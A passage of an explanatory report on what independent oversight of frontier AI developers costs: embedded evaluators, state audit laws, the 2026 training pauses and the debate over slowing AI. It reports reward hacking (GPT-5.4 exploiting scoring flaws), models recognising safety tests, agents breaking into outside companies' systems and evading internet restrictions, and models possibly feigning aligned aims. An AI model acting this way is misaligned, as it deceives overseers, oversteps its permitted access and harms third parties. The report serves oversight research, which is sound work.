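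An evaluator that runs its own tests also has to check that the results are real. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then looked at the individual runs and found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If METR had skipped this review to meet a deadline, it would have reported a figure more than twice as high as the corrected one.

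Other results are harder to settle with more checking. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if good scores might lead its developer to block its release. Reassuringly, the model answered nearly everything correctly. But in 52 percent of the test samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized a safety test, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

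Testing may also have no natural stopping point. In one British cybersecurity evaluation, letting models process 100 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest level tested. An evaluator with a larger budget might find a more dangerous capability, so the cost of an evaluation depends partly on how willing the company or regulator is to risk missing one.

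Apollo's new assessment at OpenAI will be slower than the gpt-oss review. Its six researchers have four months to examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether difficult tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice it. For the first stage, they will have access to released and unreleased models, training data and the researchers who can explain them.

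Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a removal weakens the evidence. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

### What the oversight costs

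The clearest official cost figure covers the government's expenses, not the developers'. In August 2025, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The legislature later changed the bill, so the final cost may differ. Registered auditors will pay annual fees and may pass them on to clients.

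Illinois will divide the cost of administering its act among large developers. The act includes no estimate of that cost. If it were $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of even the smallest company's revenue.

Developers will also pay for the audit and for the staff who write plans, report incidents and answer the auditor's questions. A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The largest companies may already do much of this work, in which case the law adds less than the full cost.

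Staff numbers give a rough idea of what embedded evaluators cost. Apollo's team of six will spend a combined 24 months working at OpenAI. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year, an invented figure, the total is $1 million. At the same rate, six METR researchers at Anthropic would cost $3 million for a full year. Both sums are far below the usual cost of a corporate monitorship, though monitorships normally last longer.

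These sums leave out computing, security and the time of the developer's researchers. The researchers' time could be the largest of the three, because the people who can best explain a training run are often planning the next one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many hours its staff spend with evaluators.

A shortage of evaluators could also cause delays. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and METR is already working with both companies. From 2028, every large developer that Illinois covers will need an auditor with access to technical experts in model safety. If they all need one at about the same time, fees may rise and audits may take longer.

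However, an audit can finish late without delaying a model's release. Illinois requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model, but sets no waiting period. The agreements with embedded evaluators, as announced, don't require a company to wait for a report before release either. Four months of outside work could therefore delay a release by up to four months if the company decides to wait, or not at all if the work happens during training.

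No study has measured the effect of the Illinois audits on AI research, because the first audit won't take place until 2028. The European Commission has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show a lasting change in research. The voluntary arrangements can't show the effect of mandated oversight either, because companies that invite evaluators in can also limit what the evaluators do.

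*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 about rules for frontier models but kept the rules private. Because researchers can't read the rules, future studies will also have difficulty estimating their cost.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies imposed the best-documented delays of 2026 on themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

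Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that after these incidents it had temporarily halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of those models that involved tools. Three days after the announcement, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also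 shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task.

No auditor or regulator ordered these delays, so they don't measure how much mandated oversight slows innovation, but they could distort a later study of that question. Within about four months, OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents, paused some of their work and then let in embedded evaluators. A researcher who compared the two companies with developers that had no evaluators might blame the evaluators for a slowdown that began before they arrived, as with research spending in the monitor study. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to know when each pause began and ended, which projects it stopped, and when the evaluators started work.

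## What the company evidence implies for frontier AI oversight

Until an AI law has been in force for several years, monitored firms provide the closest evidence on how much an outside overseer slows a company's research in the long run. These firms differ from frontier AI developers in four ways that could change the effect.

| | Monitored firms | Frontier AI developers | Likely cost for AI developers, compared with monitored firms |
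|---|---|---|---|
| Why oversight begins | The company admitted serious misconduct | A general rule covers every large developer | Lower for each company |
| Who does the checking | Mostly former prosecutors and other lawyers | Mostly technical evaluators | Could be higher or lower |
| How long it lasts | 31 months on average | No end date | Lower each year, higher in total |
| Who must comply | One company | All large rivals | Lower for each company, possibly higher for society |

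A monitored firm has usually just paid a penalty, may have lost some of its managers, and knows that a bad report could revive a criminal case. An AI developer that breaks the Illinois audit law risks a fine of up to $3 million. Its managers therefore have less reason than a monitored firm's managers to avoid risky research, although the European Commission's power to withdraw a model could worry them more than a fine. A general rule also covers developers that already run good safety checks, where an overseer will find less to fix and each problem found will cost more.

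Unlike corporate monitors, embedded evaluators examine unfinished models and question the people who build them, so they take up researchers' time directly. Skilled evaluators should waste less of it, because they need fewer explanations and can tell a faulty test from a dangerous model.

A company under permanent oversight can hire staff for it, automate its records and plan releases around reviews. A firm under a temporary monitor has to set all this up for a short period. The yearly cost of permanent oversight should therefore fall, but the company has to keep paying it.

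A rule that binds all rivals keeps companies from falling behind each other, but makes society more likely to lose the ideas they drop. When only one firm cancels projects, it may lose customers to its rivals, but those rivals can also pursue the ideas it dropped. If a rule leads every developer to cancel similar projects, only developers outside the rule are left to pursue those ideas.

These are inferences about direction, and no study has measured any of them, so researchers can't adjust the estimated 43 percent fall in monitored firms' later patents to get a figure for AI developers. The loss in the monitor study appeared late, which is a reason to keep measuring for years.

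### Better measures than patents

Patents require inventors to publish how their inventions work, but AI developers try hard to keep their training methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, explained the cuts by saying that revealing what drives the company's progress could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was talking about the report, so the conclusion that developers also leave their most important methods unpatented is an inference.

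Patents are also a slow measure of innovation. A grant usually takes two years, while a leading AI model typically holds first place for about seven weeks. Estimating a patent's value requires a share price, and Anthropic was still preparing for its stock market debut in November 2026. Four other measures would suit AI developers better.

Researchers can compare a company's public release dates with its plans, but those dates don't capture progress on models that the company hasn't released. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How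 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Capability scores can include unreleased models if the developer shares its results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score, and Anthropic has its own version. METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

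The estimate depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's own earlier figure, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

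With this much uncertainty, an effect of oversight could easily go undetected. If evaluators slowed Anthropic's progress by 10 percent, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7, well within the interval. Anthropic also let in embedded evaluators while its progress was speeding up, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make it look as if the evaluators had made research faster. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it is unsure of the figure.

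Research staff time would measure the burden more directly. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. If each interview took two hours of an employee's time, an invented figure, the total would be only about 30 hours. That excludes the time of staff who gathered the data and decided what to remove from the report. Developers should log all these hours as they occur, because employees' impressions are unreliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

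Developers could also record how much computing power they spend on research and how much on outside tests. A fall in the research share after evaluators arrived might mean that tests had displaced experiments. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. But records of computing power can't replace measures of progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, so a researcher who tracked only computation would have missed the speed-up.

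Even with good measures, there are too few large AI developers for a precise comparison between companies. Researchers could instead compare projects inside one company. Evaluators would choose at random which projects to examine first, and the company would record each project's progress, staff hours and computing power every month. The comparison would still be imperfect because projects share people and ideas, so a slowdown in one could spread to another.

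### Two examples of delay

Both examples are calculations, not measurements, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the highest score on its index rises by about 15 points a year.

First, suppose that all progress stops for two weeks:

15 × 14/365 = 0.58

If every leading developer stopped all work for two weeks, the index would end up about 0.6 points lower than it would have been. This assumes that the index would have risen steadily and that progress resumes at its old pace. If that pace had been twice as fast, the loss would be 1.2 points, still two weeks of progress. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer covered one kind of training at one company, so it should have slowed the field less.

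A small permanent burden can eventually delay progress more than a short stop. If oversight slowed progress by 2 percent, the index would gain 0.3 fewer points a year. That adds up to about 0.8 points over the 31 months of an average monitorship and 3 points over ten years, which is about two and a half months of progress.

Second, suppose that a developer must wait 30 days before releasing a finished model. The median time that a model has led the index is roughly seven weeks, or 49 days. If only this developer has to wait, it loses

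30/49 = 61 percent

of its time in the lead, which falls from 49 days to 19. This assumes that the next rival releases a better model on the date it had always planned and that the developer would otherwise have released its own model immediately. The loss of revenue could be much smaller than 61 percent, since many customers don't change supplier every time a new model takes the lead.

If every developer has to wait the same 30 days, the order of releases need not change, and the leader keeps its 49-day lead. The order could change if some reviews took longer than others or if a foreign rival didn't have to wait. Customers would get every model a month later, so the best model available to them would score about 1.2 points lower at any given time. But research can continue during the wait, so progress inside the companies need not slow.

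### Whether slower progress is a cost

These calculations count slower progress as a loss. Some of the people who build frontier AI now think that it could be a benefit.

One argument against slowing AI development is that people would wait longer for its benefits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes this argument even though he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, a year's delay will result in deaths that AI could have prevented, though nobody will be able to identify the victims.

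Others fear that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. If AI brings economic and military power, slowing down alone gives that power to a rival, which may be less careful. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's proposal. Chinese reactions did little to calm this fear, and according to Alberto, the newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

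The other side wants time for safety work to catch up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all the leading developers together. They wanted "the option to buy time" and said that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, according to the text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder points out that they did not ask for a pause.

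Amodei's September essay went further, calling for slower progress now. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behavior from models that weak. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make models behave as intended. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worries that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

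In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called for coordinated slowing, which they consider probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

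Some critics accept the danger but don't trust companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race could produce the worst outcomes. He also notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit Anthropic.

Much of the dispute depends on how much safer an extra year would make AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-year delay deprives society of 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. People who expect researchers to learn little in that year will estimate a smaller reduction than this. People who expect a reckless rival to take the lead may think the delay would increase the risk.

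Capability scores can't settle this, so a study of AI oversight should report its effects on speed and on safety separately. It should also distinguish delay caused by outside checks from delay caused by an agreement to slow down. Companies have promoted outside evaluators as a way to make AI safe without slowing it down, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Amodei wants evaluators partly to verify whether companies keep to an agreed pace. In that case, most of the delay would come from the agreement rather than the evaluators.

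### Design choices

Nobody has tested the following choices on frontier AI developers, so applying them there requires some inference from evidence elsewhere. That evidence is much better for some choices than for others.

The overseer should start with a fixed, written list of questions to answer, because corporate monitors' work has sometimes spread far beyond the original problem. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2009 investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, in which companies complained about monitors' cost and scope and were unsure how to resolve disputes with them. The idea that a narrower task would protect research is an inference, since the complaints don't show it.

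The scope of oversight can also be too narrow. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive unpublished data when it made this judgment. Frontier Model Forum suggests that simple checks may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while those near one may also need independent testing. A rule could specify in advance which results would widen the scope.

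Reviews that hold up a release should have a time limit. The best evidence that open-ended waiting slows research comes from the virologists who waited months for clearance. We can only infer that a deadline would help AI developers, and a rushed review can be wrong, as METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was.

Starting the review early would reduce this conflict, because the Frontier Model Forum finds reviews of test methods most valuable while the developer can still change the tests. The review period could begin when the developer hands over the agreed material, so that the developer gains nothing by being slow. At the deadline, the reviewer would publish the finished work and list what remained. Only a serious finding would extend the wait.

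The same duties should apply to all large rivals. This follows from the arithmetic on the 30-day wait and from the July signatories' account of competitive pressure, but no study has compared equal and unequal rules for AI developers. The duties should phase in as a developer grows, because a sharp size threshold could discourage innovation by companies just below it, as in France. Equal rules may still affect companies unequally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

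A rule can protect secrets by limiting what overseers see or what they publish, and Anthropic limits both. It withholds its models' architecture from embedded evaluators because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Developers clearly fear leaks, but it is unknown whether leaks would reduce research.

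Limiting publication weakens the check less. METR could use the evidence that Anthropic later removed from its report, although readers have to trust METR's judgment. A government agency with the right to read the full version could check that judgment without making the secrets public. This proposal is also an inference, and it would work only if the agency had good security and enough technical staff.

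The evidence that overseers need technical skill is fairly good, though much of it comes from developers and their industry body. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors or unexpected sensitivity to small changes in wording. These outsiders need to understand AI systems, statistics and the particular danger, such as biology for biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators must know how a test can mislead them, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Skilled evaluators may also save researchers' time, though this is an inference. A law that demanded such skills immediately could worsen the shortage of evaluators.

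If the benefits of oversight disappear when the overseer leaves, oversight should continue. Violations rose again after corporate monitors left, but the violations were mostly ordinary offenses, so applying this finding to dangerous AI is an inference. In California, injuries fell after surprise inspections and stayed lower for at least five years without an inspector permanently on site. Inspectors could return at any time, which may have been enough to keep companies careful.

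An AI law could therefore give evaluators a permanent right of access but vary the size of the team, with more evaluators present during major training runs and fewer between them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also favors permanent embedded evaluators, because he thinks they would make companies' promises easier to verify. OpenAI's announced agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only weeks or months, so those evaluators could be gone before a problem first appears in a later training run.
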